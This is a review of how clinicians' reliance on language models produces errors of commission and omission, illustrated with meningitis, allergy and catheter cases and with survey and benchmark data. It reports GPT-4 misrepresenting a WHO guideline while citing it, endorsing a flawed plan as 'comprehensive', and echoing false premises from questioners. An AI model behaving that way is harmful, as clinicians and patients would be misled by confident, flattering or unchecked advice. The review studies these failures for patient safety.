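# Errors of commission and omission when clinicians rely on language models for decisions

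## What the two kinds of error are, and how clinicians use language models

A clinician who relies on a computer's advice can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is doing something harmful because the advice was mistaken. An error of omission is failing to do something the patient needed because the advice left it out. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, drew this distinction for settings such as the cockpit well before chatbots were widely used. It now matters in everyday medicine because physicians ask language models (programs that learn from large collections of text and answer in ordinary prose) what to do for a particular patient.

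Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a specific patient. The simplest kind follows rules written by people. For example, if a physician orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, the program displays a warning. Anyone with access can read that rule, and it covers only one question. Programs that interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, perform a harder but still fixed task.

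People had wider ambitions for computers in medicine from early on. A 1970 essay, "Medicine and the Machine", predicted that physician and computer would "engage in frequent dialogue", with the computer suggesting diagnoses and the safest course of action. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) quote the passage in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, and remark that the promise long went unfulfilled. Language models come much closer to fulfilling it. They accept any question and write a whole plan, with tests, drugs, doses and follow-up. But because nobody wrote a rule for the case, nobody can look up in advance what the answer will cover and what it will miss.

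### Three forms of use

In a chat consultation, the physician describes the case to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and asks for advice. The model relies on its training and that description, so it cannot account for case details the physician leaves out. These conversations tend to be short. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study in which 101 US generalist physicians worked through written cases. When they used the AI, they averaged 1.8 exchanges with it.

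A retrieval-based system searches medical sources, then answers with citations to them. Bagla (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, explains that these systems are practical because the operator can keep answers current by adding to the database, without retraining the model. The best-known example is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified medical professionals in the United States. It draws on the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals, among others, under agreements with their publishers.

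The third form is a checker that runs in the background of the patient record. It reads what the clinician enters and, without being asked, displays a warning when something looks wrong or missing. The warning appears on screen much as the old drug alert does, but it could cover a range of topics similar to a chatbot's. Bagla points out that anything needing deep integration with the record system has to come from the employer, while a chatbot needs only a browser. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, a survey by the British Society for Rheumatology, found that 78 of 173 respondents used ChatGPT in clinical practice and four used an AI-based decision-support system. This difference in access probably explains part of that gap. The German trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of future general practitioners, also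 used AI mainly as a personal aid, outside the practice's own systems.

The kind of error to expect depends on whether a physician asks a model a question or waits for it to give a warning. A physician who asks a chatbot about a dose knows that the answer concerns the dose, but one who has a checker switched on and sees no warning may assume that the whole plan is safe.

### How many clinicians use them

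The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% named at least one way they use AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) These figures cover all kinds of AI, including software that drafts visit notes or translates. Uses closer to clinical decisions are less common: 39% use AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% use it to assist with diagnosis.

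Usage logs, unlike surveys, do not depend on what people recall or how they read the question. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a study, published in JAMA in October 2026, that used OpenEvidence's logs to follow about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and over that time these clinicians submitted 270 million queries. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, chiefly treatment and management, and another 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least equipped to notice a bad answer.

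Other recent figures vary with the question asked. *1 big number* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey in which 89% of primary care clinicians had used an AI tool for work in the past year and 78% had used one to look up medications, but only 20% had any formal training in AI. The survey sampled 1,007 clinicians and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026). The figures for daily use come from companies with an interest in reporting high numbers. Doximity, which runs an online network for physicians, found that more than half of physicians use AI daily, according to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use its product daily, according to the AMA's *More than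 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

Clinicians who use AI do not necessarily use it often. Bagla surveyed the hospitalists (clinicians who care for inpatients) of one large US teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work, 28 of them OpenEvidence and four ChatGPT, and 31 of the 36 used it to decide on tests or treatments. Yet most chose the answer "rarely", which the questionnaire defined as up to a quarter of the time. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* found lower use in Britain in January 2025, when 25% of 1,005 general practitioners used generative AI in their practice. Of those users, 24% asked it about treatment options, or about 6% of all respondents, though the survey is now almost two years old.

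### Automation bias, and two meanings for each error

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It is the proposed link between a model's mistake and harm to a patient. Definitions differ slightly. Schwartz and colleagues describe it as undue trust in automated output while ignoring information that contradicts it. This fits errors of commission best, because the clinician disregards contrary evidence that is available. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes it as a tendency to over-rely on automation, particularly under time pressure or a heavy workload. AHRQ uses a separate term, automation complacency, for poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails.

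The bias is one cause of over-reliance, which means following wrong advice for any reason. A physician who checks a wrong recommendation against the guideline, misreads the guideline and goes ahead has over-relied on the model despite trying to check it. Under-reliance means ignoring advice that is right.

The terms "commission" and "omission" are more confusing because two groups of researchers use them differently. Human-factors researchers use them to classify what the clinician does in response to a machine, while researchers who test language models use them to classify what the model writes. Wu and colleagues belong to the second group. Their benchmark, NOHARM, scores the potential harm of advice on specialist-consultation cases. They define commission as recommending an inappropriate action and omission as leaving out an appropriate one.

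| | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Human-factors research: the clinician's conduct | Acting on wrong automated advice | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it |
| Studies of model output: the text of the advice | Recommending something harmful | Leaving out a needed action |

In the simplest cases, both meanings give the same label, which may be why the ambiguity is so rarely noticed. Schwartz and colleagues predicted in 2023 that automation bias would produce errors of both kinds. Their examples, starting treatment too early and failing to ask about allergies, fit either meaning.

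Human-factors researchers and a NOHARM-style scorer can classify the same mistake differently. Suppose a program wrongly warns that an antibiotic is dangerous for a patient, and the doctor believes it and withholds the drug. In human-factors terms this is an error of commission, because the doctor acted on wrong automated advice. A NOHARM-style scorer would record an omission, because the plan lacks a needed treatment. If the program instead fails to flag a dangerous interaction and the doctor prescribes the drug, human-factors researchers call it an omission, even though the patient has taken something harmful. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing led to an overall increase in prescribing errors.

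A percentage of "omissions" means little unless we know whether the model or the clinician left out the step. Wu and colleagues find that more than 80% of the severe errors in model recommendations are omissions, meaning steps missing from the model's advice. We can't infer from this how many clinicians would have skipped those steps, and many would have taken them unprompted. The clinicians in their randomized study also showed under-reliance, which neither human-factors category covers, by frequently leaving out valuable steps that the AI had recommended.

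### From a model's error to a patient's injury

For a model's mistake to hurt someone, four things have to happen. The model errs. The clinician accepts the error. No later check by a pharmacist, a nurse or other software catches it. And the patient is injured, since plenty of wrong treatments do no lasting damage. The chance of injury by this route in any one consultation is a product:

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{uncaught} \mid \text{accepted}) \times P(\text{injured} \mid \text{uncaught})$$

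In a hypothetical example, one plan in ten contains a serious error, clinicians accept half of those errors, later checks miss half of the accepted errors, and one in five of the missed errors injures the patient. The result is one injury in 200 consultations. A high rate of serious errors can therefore lead to a much lower rate of injury. These rates also affect one another. AHRQ warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely fails, so a better model could make fewer serious errors while clinicians accept a larger share of them.

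Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of an older technology that shows part of the chain from error to harm, using electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of all cases it led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs or anticoagulants. An unneeded anticoagulant exposes a patient to a risk of bleeding, but not every patient who takes one bleeds.

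Most studies cover only part of this chain. A benchmark such as NOHARM measures only the model's errors. Wu and colleagues write of the "potential" for harm if someone applied the recommendations directly, which in effect assumes that the clinician accepts everything and that no later check works. Experiments with planted errors, which researchers put into the advice on purpose, measure how often clinicians accept them but not how often such errors arise on their own. Their written cases also leave out later checks, such as a pharmacist's review. Randomized studies that give physicians a real model and grade their plans, as Wu and colleagues also did, capture the combined effect of the model's errors, the physicians' responses and the benefits of the advice, but they don't measure what happens to patients either.

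Usage logs record how often clinicians use a model, and so how often the chain could begin. Anupam Jena, corresponding author on the OpenEvidence study, said that information on how AI use affects patients is still limited, and his study did not examine this. Data from working clinics can in principle cover all four links, but serious injuries are rare enough that a study needs a great many patients to detect a difference. Incident reports start with an injury and depend on someone tracing it back to a piece of advice.

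The third link is weaker for omissions than for wrong orders. A wrong prescription still has to get past a pharmacist and often a nurse, so AHRQ slightly understates the safeguards when it calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output. But if nobody orders a needed test, the pharmacist and nurse have no order to check. Some safeguards, such as checklists and order forms that require an allergy entry, can catch omissions, but only those that someone foresaw.

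Much the same asymmetry holds when the clinician first reads the answer. The reader can compare a wrong statement with memory, look it up, or open the citation beside it. An omission leaves no sentence to check, and a citation can only support what the answer contains. To notice the gap, the reader needs an independent idea of what a complete plan would include, which is often what they hoped to get from the model, especially outside their own specialty. This argument is based on the nature of the task and does not establish how large the difference is in practice.

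Researchers face the same difficulty when they count omissions. Before Wu and colleagues could score omissions, they needed a list of the actions a physician might plausibly take in each case, with specialists' ratings of every action. For 100 base cases, the lists contained 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case, and 12,747 ratings. A physician reading a chatbot's answer between two appointments has to think of the possible actions from memory.

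## Three clinical examples: early HIV treatment, an unasked allergy and a catheter left in place

Schwartz and colleagues wrote their 2023 viewpoint for infectious-disease specialists, whom other doctors consult about difficult infections. In 2017, 79.5% of US counties had no such specialist. Schwartz and colleagues expect someone to propose language models to fill this gap, and they warn that a model's advice is most dangerous when clinicians work outside their own field.

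The article predicts one error of commission, which is starting HIV drugs too early in a patient with cryptococcal meningitis. The predicted omissions are failing to ask about allergies and failing to recommend removing a central venous catheter from a patient with the yeast *Candida* in the blood. The transcript printed with the article covers only the meningitis case, and the authors did not observe any clinician using a model. Their evidence on how clinicians behave comes from older technology, such as software that reads mammograms and electrocardiograms. The article therefore shows that a model could write dangerous advice, but only predicts that clinicians would follow it.

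### The meningitis transcript

Cryptococcal meningitis is a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It mostly affects people whose immune systems have been badly weakened by HIV. The authors asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for a detailed management plan. Much of the answer was sound, including confirming the diagnosis by lumbar puncture (drawing spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back) and treating with amphotericin B and flucytosine, followed by fluconazole. But the authors called two other items in the same confidently worded list "dangerously wrong".

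One concerned pressure inside the skull, a major cause of death in this disease. GPT-3.5 recommended the drugs acetazolamide and mannitol, or concentrated salt solution, and "consideration of CSF drainage if necessary" (CSF is spinal fluid). Drainage should come first. *Cryptococcal Infection in Advanced HIV-Associated Immunosuppression*, a 2026 case series, notes that the main guidelines call for repeated lumbar punctures, and that drugs like mannitol should not replace them. GPT-3.5 made an error of commission by recommending the wrong treatment, and came close to an error of omission by making the right one conditional. Anyone scoring the plan would have to decide whether "if necessary" counts as recommending drainage.

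The other error was the advice to start antiretroviral therapy, the drug combination that suppresses HIV, as soon as possible and within two weeks of the first antifungal dose.

Researchers at Microsoft had suggested using GPT-4, the newer model, to check text that other models write. Schwartz and colleagues tried this by pasting the plan into a chat with GPT-4, which called it "comprehensive and well-informed". When they asked when to start HIV treatment and requested references, GPT-4 repeated the two-week advice and cited a 2018 guideline from the World Health Organization (WHO). The guideline exists, but in it WHO recommends deferring HIV treatment until four to six weeks after antifungal treatment begins, because starting immediately increases the risk of death. A misreported guideline is arguably worse than an invented one, since a reader who checks only that the document exists will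 be reassured.

Finally, the authors asked about a trial that had found higher mortality with early treatment, and gave its year as 2010. GPT-4 immediately accepted the point and described the result correctly, but it repeated the year 2010 even though the reference below its reply gave the correct year, 2014. Schwartz and colleagues call this "falsehood mimicry", meaning that a model accepts a false statement in the question. They cite another test in which ChatGPT gave advice on "*Streptococcus aureus*" without noting that no such bacterium exists (the questioner had garbled *Staphylococcus aureus*).

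GPT-4 gave the right answer only after the physician had supplied it. A physician who did not know of the trial would have had no reason to ask about it. Its change of answer was also weak evidence that the trial was right, because the model had accepted the wrong year just as readily.

We can't estimate from this transcript how often either model makes these mistakes, because it records a single series of exchanges and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. It does show that a second model can approve a flawed answer.

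### Why early HIV treatment can kill

"Start HIV treatment as soon as possible" is usually good advice, which is probably why the error sounds natural. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes research for clinicians, noted that studies increasingly favored early treatment in patients with other infections resulting from HIV, including tuberculosis. Meningitis appeared to be an exception, but the evidence on cryptococcal meningitis was mixed until a randomized trial in Uganda and South Africa.

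*Timing of antiretroviral therapy after diagnosis of cryptococcal meningitis* (Boulware, Meya and colleagues, 2014) reports that trial, which enrolled 177 adults who had never taken HIV drugs. All received amphotericin B and fluconazole for two weeks. The investigators randomly assigned 88 patients to start HIV treatment one to two weeks after diagnosis and 89 to start at five weeks. After 26 weeks, 40 patients in the early group (45%) had died, compared with 27 in the deferred group (30%), or roughly one extra death for every seven patients treated early. The hazard ratio was 1.73 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.82), meaning that the risk of death at any given time was about 73% higher in the early group.

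The extra deaths came between the second and fifth weeks after diagnosis. The most likely explanation is that a recovering immune system attacks the fungus and inflames the brain. Patients who had very few white cells in their spinal fluid at the start did especially badly with early treatment (hazard ratio 3.87). *Early ART After Cryptococcal Meningitis Is Associated With Cerebrospinal Fluid Pleocytosis*, a laboratory study of samples from the trial, found that white cell counts had risen past the study's threshold by day 14 in 10 of 36 such patients in the early group and in none of the 27 in the deferred group. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, and the rate of recognized inflammatory reactions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

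The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. According to *Recent advances in managing HIV-associated cryptococcal meningitis*, recruitment stopped at 177 of a planned 500 patients because of the difference in deaths, and trials that stop early for this reason tend to exaggerate effects. The review also cites a pooled analysis of four trials with 294 adults, in which early treatment raised the risk of death by 42%, though the lower end of that estimate was only 2%.

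It's also less clear whether the result applies everywhere. NEJM Journal Watch noted that no randomized trial had come from a high-income country, and *Clinical features and prognostic factors of cryptococcal infections in HIV-infected patients* describes an analysis of European and US cohorts in which early treatment did not significantly increase deaths. A later Chinese trial, *The Effect of Early vs. Deferred Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation in HIV-Infected Patients*, found no significant difference in survival overall. But its early group started HIV treatment two to five weeks into antifungal treatment, mostly after the window that GPT-3.5 had recommended. WHO (2025) kept its advice to defer HIV treatment.

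The patient's treatment history also matters. Moyo (2025) notes that in recent studies more than half of the people with HIV who developed this meningitis were taking HIV drugs or had taken them before. The evidence for waiting comes from people who had never taken them. A model asked "when should I start treatment?" should therefore first ask whether the patient has already had HIV treatment, and it omits this question if it just replies "four to six weeks".

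Suppose a hospital physician with no HIV specialist nearby follows GPT-3.5's plan and orders standard HIV tablets at standard doses in the second week. Software that checks doses and interactions may not flag the order, and a pharmacist would object only if they connected it with the meningitis and remembered the exception. An infectious-disease specialist would probably stop the order, as would a physician who read the WHO guideline.

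A national guideline might not help. *Standard of care in advanced HIV disease*, a review of guidelines from eight African countries, found that most advised deferral, but the Republic of the Congo's guideline gave no clear timeline and Ivory Coast's did not address the question.

If the error reached the patient, the hospital might never discover it. Cryptococcal meningitis killed 30% of patients even in the deferred group, so a death in the fourth week would look like the normal course of the disease, and probably nobody would file an incident report. Boulware and colleagues could see the harm only by comparing two groups.

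### The allergy nobody asked about

In a true allergy to penicillin, the immune system reacts to the drug. The most dangerous reaction is anaphylaxis, in which blood pressure falls and the airways narrow within minutes, and it can be fatal. Physicians therefore learn to ask about allergies before prescribing an antibiotic, and a specialist giving advice by telephone will usually ask too.

If a physician describes a patient with pneumonia and asks which antibiotic to use, a chatbot may suggest amoxicillin-clavulanate without asking about allergies. That is reasonable for most patients but dangerous for a few who are allergic to penicillin. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, but the drug's name doesn't include that word. The physician could still ask the patient about allergies. The forecast by Schwartz and colleagues depends on the physician assuming that a complete-looking answer leaves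 nothing to ask. That is plausible, but Schwartz and colleagues don't test it in their viewpoint.

This error is subject to more checks than the other two. Besides the allergy alert and the pharmacist's review, a nurse often asks the patient about allergies before the first dose. But the alert and the pharmacist depend largely on the record. If nobody asked at admission, the allergy field may be empty and no warning appears. That leaves the nurse's question, which a confused or unconscious patient can't answer.

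Asking about allergies and recording the answer can also cause harm, because many recorded penicillin allergies are mistaken. A child with a viral infection gets a rash while taking amoxicillin, a parent reports an allergy, and the label stays in the record for decades. Other people are labeled allergic when they only had nausea, which is a side effect. Genuine allergies also often fade with time. When allergists test people with the label, most tolerate penicillin.

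Meanwhile, the label steers them towards other drugs. When drugs related to penicillin can treat a *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infection, they generally work better than vancomycin, a common substitute. Some alternatives also kill a wider range of gut bacteria, which allows *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe and sometimes fatal diarrhea, to grow.

Here the physician may include the error in the question by writing, "The patient is allergic to penicillin. What should I give?" A model that only names vancomycin has accepted the premise, much as GPT-4 accepted the wrong year. It would be better for the model to ask what the reaction was, how long ago it happened and whether the patient has taken a related drug since. The usual checks would miss the error, because the software would warn against the better drug and the pharmacist would see an order that agrees with the record.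 Only someone who questions the label can correct it, perhaps by referring the patient for testing.

So adding "check for allergies" to every answer does not solve the problem. A reviewer looking for omissions would credit the model for the line, but a physician who followed it and found a mistaken allergy label might withhold the best drug.

### The catheter left in place

A central venous catheter is a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart to deliver drugs or nutrition over days or weeks. *Candida* lives harmlessly on most people's skin and in their gut, but causes a serious infection if it reaches the blood. *Overview of Risk Factors and Diagnosis of Invasive Candidiasis* estimates that 40% to 50% of these bloodstream infections are linked to an intravenous catheter.

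The yeast persists on the plastic by forming a biofilm, a layer of cells embedded in their own protective material. Azoles, the drug family that includes fluconazole, may work poorly there. *A Narrative Review of Invasive Candidiasis in the Intensive Care Unit* attributes this to metabolic changes in cells inside the biofilm. The drug might clear yeast from the blood while the catheter keeps releasing more.

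International guidelines therefore recommend removing the catheter when it is the suspected source of the infection and the patient does not have neutropenia (a severe shortage of infection-fighting white cells), according to the review *Candidemia* (2025). The latest consensus suggests removing it as soon as possible, within 48 to 72 hours, although nobody has established the best time.

The evidence behind this advice is much weaker than the evidence on HIV treatment, because it compares patients whose physicians chose to remove the catheter with patients whose physicians did not. Patients who die within hours have no chance to have it removed, so their deaths count against leaving it in. *Risk factors for mortality in Stenotrophomonas maltophilia bacteraemia*, a Japanese study of a different bloodstream infection, describes this problem, which statisticians call immortal time bias. It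 adds that some patients are too unstable for the procedure even when their physicians want to do it.

In *Persistence, Source Control, and Secondary Bacterial Bloodstream Infection in Catheter-Related Candidemia*, a small 2026 cohort study, 10 of the 12 patients who kept their catheters died. Nine of the 12 had implanted ports that their physicians could not remove because of clinical constraints, so we can't tell from the raw numbers how many deaths were due to the catheter and how many to whatever prevented its removal.

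Nucci, Anaissie and colleagues (2010) challenged the guidelines most directly in *Early Removal of Central Venous Catheter in Patients with Candidemia*. They reanalyzed data on 842 adults from two randomized trials of antifungal drugs. The trials had followed all the patients closely but had not assigned anyone to keep or lose a catheter. Patients whose catheters were removed within 24 or 48 hours of starting treatment survived more often, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for severity of illness, age and persistent neutropenia. Even before adjustment, early removal had not cleared the yeast from the blood any faster, which is surprising if the catheter was the main source of the infection. One possible reason is that in many patients the yeast had come from somewhere else, such as the gut.

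Later studies disagree. In children, *Epidemiology, Species Susceptibility, and Mortality Risk Factors of Pediatric Candidemia* found that 15.3% died after catheter removal and 39.6% died without it, but again the association did not hold after adjustment. *Clinical Characteristics, Management, and 30-Day Mortality Predictors*, which covered 465 episodes in children, found that failure to remove the catheter was associated with a more than sixfold risk of death even after adjustment. A Lebanese study, *Predominance of Candida Glabrata among Non-albicans Candida Species*, also found lower adjusted mortality with removal. Researchers can adjust only for what the records contain, and ordinary adjustment does not remove immortal time bias. Both problems probably contribute to the sixfold figure.

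Nucci, quoted by The Doctor's Channel, first asks whether the patient still needs the catheter and removes it if not. If the patient does need it, Nucci asks whether the infection came from the catheter, because removal is then more likely to help. Otherwise, Nucci considers it reasonable to start treatment, wait some days and reconsider if the patient doesn't respond.

Both sides of this dispute would want the physician to think about the catheter, so a model that recommends a good antifungal but never mentions the catheter has left out something that matters. A model that discusses the catheter and suggests keeping it for now is harder to fault. A grader who follows the guidelines strictly might record that advice as a serious omission, while Nucci might call it sensible.

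Staff could easily miss this error. A physician sees "yeast" on a blood culture report and asks a chatbot which drug to use. The model names a suitable one with the correct dose. The pharmacist confirms the dose and the nurse gives the drug, but no one has considered removing the catheter. An infectious-disease specialist may raise the question during a visit, or nurses may raise it when they review whether each line is still needed. Otherwise, repeat blood cultures that keep growing *Candida* may prompt someone to look for a source, but that takes days.

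Even when no AI was involved, these checks often failed or led to a decision to keep the catheter. *Candidemia in ICU Patients*, a study of intensive-care units in Brazil, found that about half of patients with *Candida* in the blood did not have the catheter removed. Some of those patients may have needed to keep it. Still, a model that reliably prompted clinicians to consider removing the catheter could improve on ordinary practice in such units, even if it sometimes omitted other things.

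### Tests on bloodstream infections since 2023

Researchers have since studied series of real patients rather than single transcripts, though the best-described studies used GPT-4. *The Role of ChatGPT and AI Chatbots in Optimizing Antibiotic Therapy* describes a 2024 study in which Maillard and colleagues compared GPT-4's advice with that of infectious-disease consultants in 44 bloodstream infections. GPT-4's proposed diagnostic workup was satisfactory in 80% of cases, but its suggestions were harmful in up to 16%.

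Tassone, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, gave a GPT-4 chatbot the narrower task of interpreting a rapid test that identifies the microbe in a blood culture and then recommending what to do. They compared it with the hospital's antimicrobial stewardship program, a team that reviews how colleagues prescribe antibiotics. They gave the chatbot local and published guidelines and prompted it to reason step by step, so it had more help than GPT-3.5 had in the meningitis transcript.

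According to *Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship*, a 2026 review, the chatbot's recommendations were harmful or inadequate in 13% of cases, compared with 4% for the team. The chatbot interpreted the test well but did worse at choosing treatment and further tests. Access to the guidelines evidently did not ensure that it applied them. But "harmful or inadequate" combines the two kinds of error, so the 13% could include both a wrong drug and a missing instruction about a catheter.

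The same review describes a comparison of 14 language models on managing infections. The models chose the correct drug in 30% to 72% of cases and the correct dose in 27% to 97%, so a clinician's risk of receiving bad advice depended heavily on which model they used. Accuracy fell as the cases became more complex and the microbes harder to treat.

GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and the leading models of October 2026 are several generations newer, so neither the 13% nor the 16% is a good estimate of what a physician would get today. A model that chooses the correct drug could still fail to catch the omissions described in the viewpoint. A researcher could test this by mentioning a catheter in the patient's history, asking only which antifungal to give, and recording whether the model's answer mentions the catheter. For allergies, the researcher could leave out the allergy history and record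 whether the answer includes a question about it.

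## Three views of the danger

A model might recommend the right antifungal drug but fail to mention removing the catheter. Researchers disagree about how much such an omission matters if a clinician reviews the answer. Some expect the clinician to miss it, so they consider review a weak safeguard. Others say clinicians often forget such steps when working without a model, and they worry more about clinicians ignoring good advice. Still others think clinicians may trust a model too much or too little, depending on when and how its advice appears.

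### Why a clinician's review may be a weak safeguard

In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. They call the assumption behind these recommendations "fragile", because clinicians who are already short of time and attention would also have to detect errors reliably in systems they can't inspect.

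A language model writes wrong advice as fluently as correct advice, so clinicians can't spot an error from the tone. Schwartz and colleagues add that people tend to avoid mental effort, so they often accept automated output at face value. The researchers also expect clinicians to challenge advice least when it matches their hopes. For example, a physician who wants to send a patient home too early might ask the model for an oral antibiotic and receive a suggestion with no warning about the discharge.

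Accuracy can make this worse, because clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely fails. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' work, but clinicians may get that benefit only by reviewing its output less carefully. This argument is strong because it applies even to diligent clinicians, since a physician who reworked every plan from scratch would save no time.

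Khera, Simon and Ross (2023), in *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, argue that deferring to a model may benefit patients where the model performs well and harm them where it doesn't, and that time pressure is likely to compound the errors. Their editorial accompanied an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, some with help from a model that read chest X-rays. When the model was systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in a language model's advice to physicians, share the editorial's concern.

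Even a clinician who notices an error may go along with it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and facing liability if the tool turns out to be right. This differs from automation bias because the endocrinologist has weighed the evidence, so training people to spot errors would not fix it. Schwartz and colleagues cite legal scholars who concluded that physicians can probably also be held liable if they follow AI advice that departs from the standard of care.

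People who distrust human review disagree about what to do instead. Schwartz and colleagues wanted clinicians to cut back on using language models for medical decisions until better versions had passed rigorous clinical tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, call current oversight "symbolic" and want to move liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. They add that constant human review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where each clinician sees very many patients.

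### Why the fair comparison is care without the tool

Wu and colleagues respond to worries about AI advice by asking "compared with what?" A generalist who asks a chatbot about a difficult case may have no specialist to ask, or may wait weeks for one. Errors of omission also account for much of ordinary human error in medicine. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing in every case, and it had more potential for severe harm than any model they tested.

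An adviser who does nothing is a weak comparison, because physicians without AI still treat their patients. A generalist with the usual reference sources is a fairer one. Wu and colleagues also made that comparison in their randomized study, and physicians with access to AI wrote better plans. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that a clinician in Kenya credits a program that checks her notes with leading her to refer a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Otherwise, she said, the child "would have just gone home". Her account doesn't show how often this happens, or how often the same program misleads someone.

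Physicians in the randomized study often left out good suggestions from the AI, and if this is typical, distrusting every answer is unsafe. Under-reliance harms patients when physicians fail to order tests or start treatments that they need. These omissions are also harder to detect than errors caused by following bad advice. An investigator may find the text of bad advice that a physician followed, but few people would search a chat log for a good suggestion that a physician ignored.

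The size of this loss is uncertain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which physicians may not have considered part of their task, even though the instructions asked for them. Their automated grader also tended to count an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Physicians may therefore have carried out some of the "ignored" advice anyway.

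Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who try to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills through relying on it. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical work by 2030. One of the four authors, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist whose firm promotes the essay on its website. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also reports that AI alone can beat people who have access to the same AI, but acknowledges that the tests behind this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

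Emanuel and Schwartz, with their respective co-authors, agree that human review is unreliable, but one group would remove the reviewer and the other would restrict the AI. Wu and colleagues' results give some reason to keep both the reviewer and the AI, because the physicians and the AI made different mistakes. A plan that combined the physician's ideas with all of the AI's suggestions would therefore have scored higher than either alone.

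Sumant Ranji, a physician who worked on NOHARM, objects to the kind of evidence that Emanuel and colleagues use. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he argues that most of these studies measure steps in care, such as choosing a test, often with simulated patients. He adds that decades of work on hospital quality show that improving such steps does not always make patients healthier. He cites a Kenyan trial in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. His objection also applies to the plans that Wu and colleagues graded.

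### Why timing and presentation may decide the outcome

Studies of AI advice in medicine have had mixed results, and it is often unclear why a tool helped in one place and failed in another. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies to look for the factors responsible. People who build and test these tools explain the mixed results by saying that the same advice can have different effects depending on how a clinician receives it.

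Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, developed a background checker called AI Consult. Several authors work for Penda or OpenAI, which funded the study and makes the model used in the tool. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

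Penda rebuilt the tool to run without a request. The developers first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A serious concern produces a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, a moderate one produces a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, and a green check mark means the model found none.

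Too many red alerts would lead clinicians to ignore all of them. In early tests, the tool often gave a red alert when part of the patient's history was missing. Korom and colleagues say that these alerts weren't unreasonable, but that acting on all of them would have disrupted the clinics' way of working too much. Penda therefore made the rule more lenient, in effect letting some omissions pass so that clinicians would keep reading the other warnings.

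Even so, during the first month clinicians resolved only slightly more red alerts than colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell substantially. Penda had also made the software faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole change, but clinicians' willingness to act on the tool's advice could clearly change.

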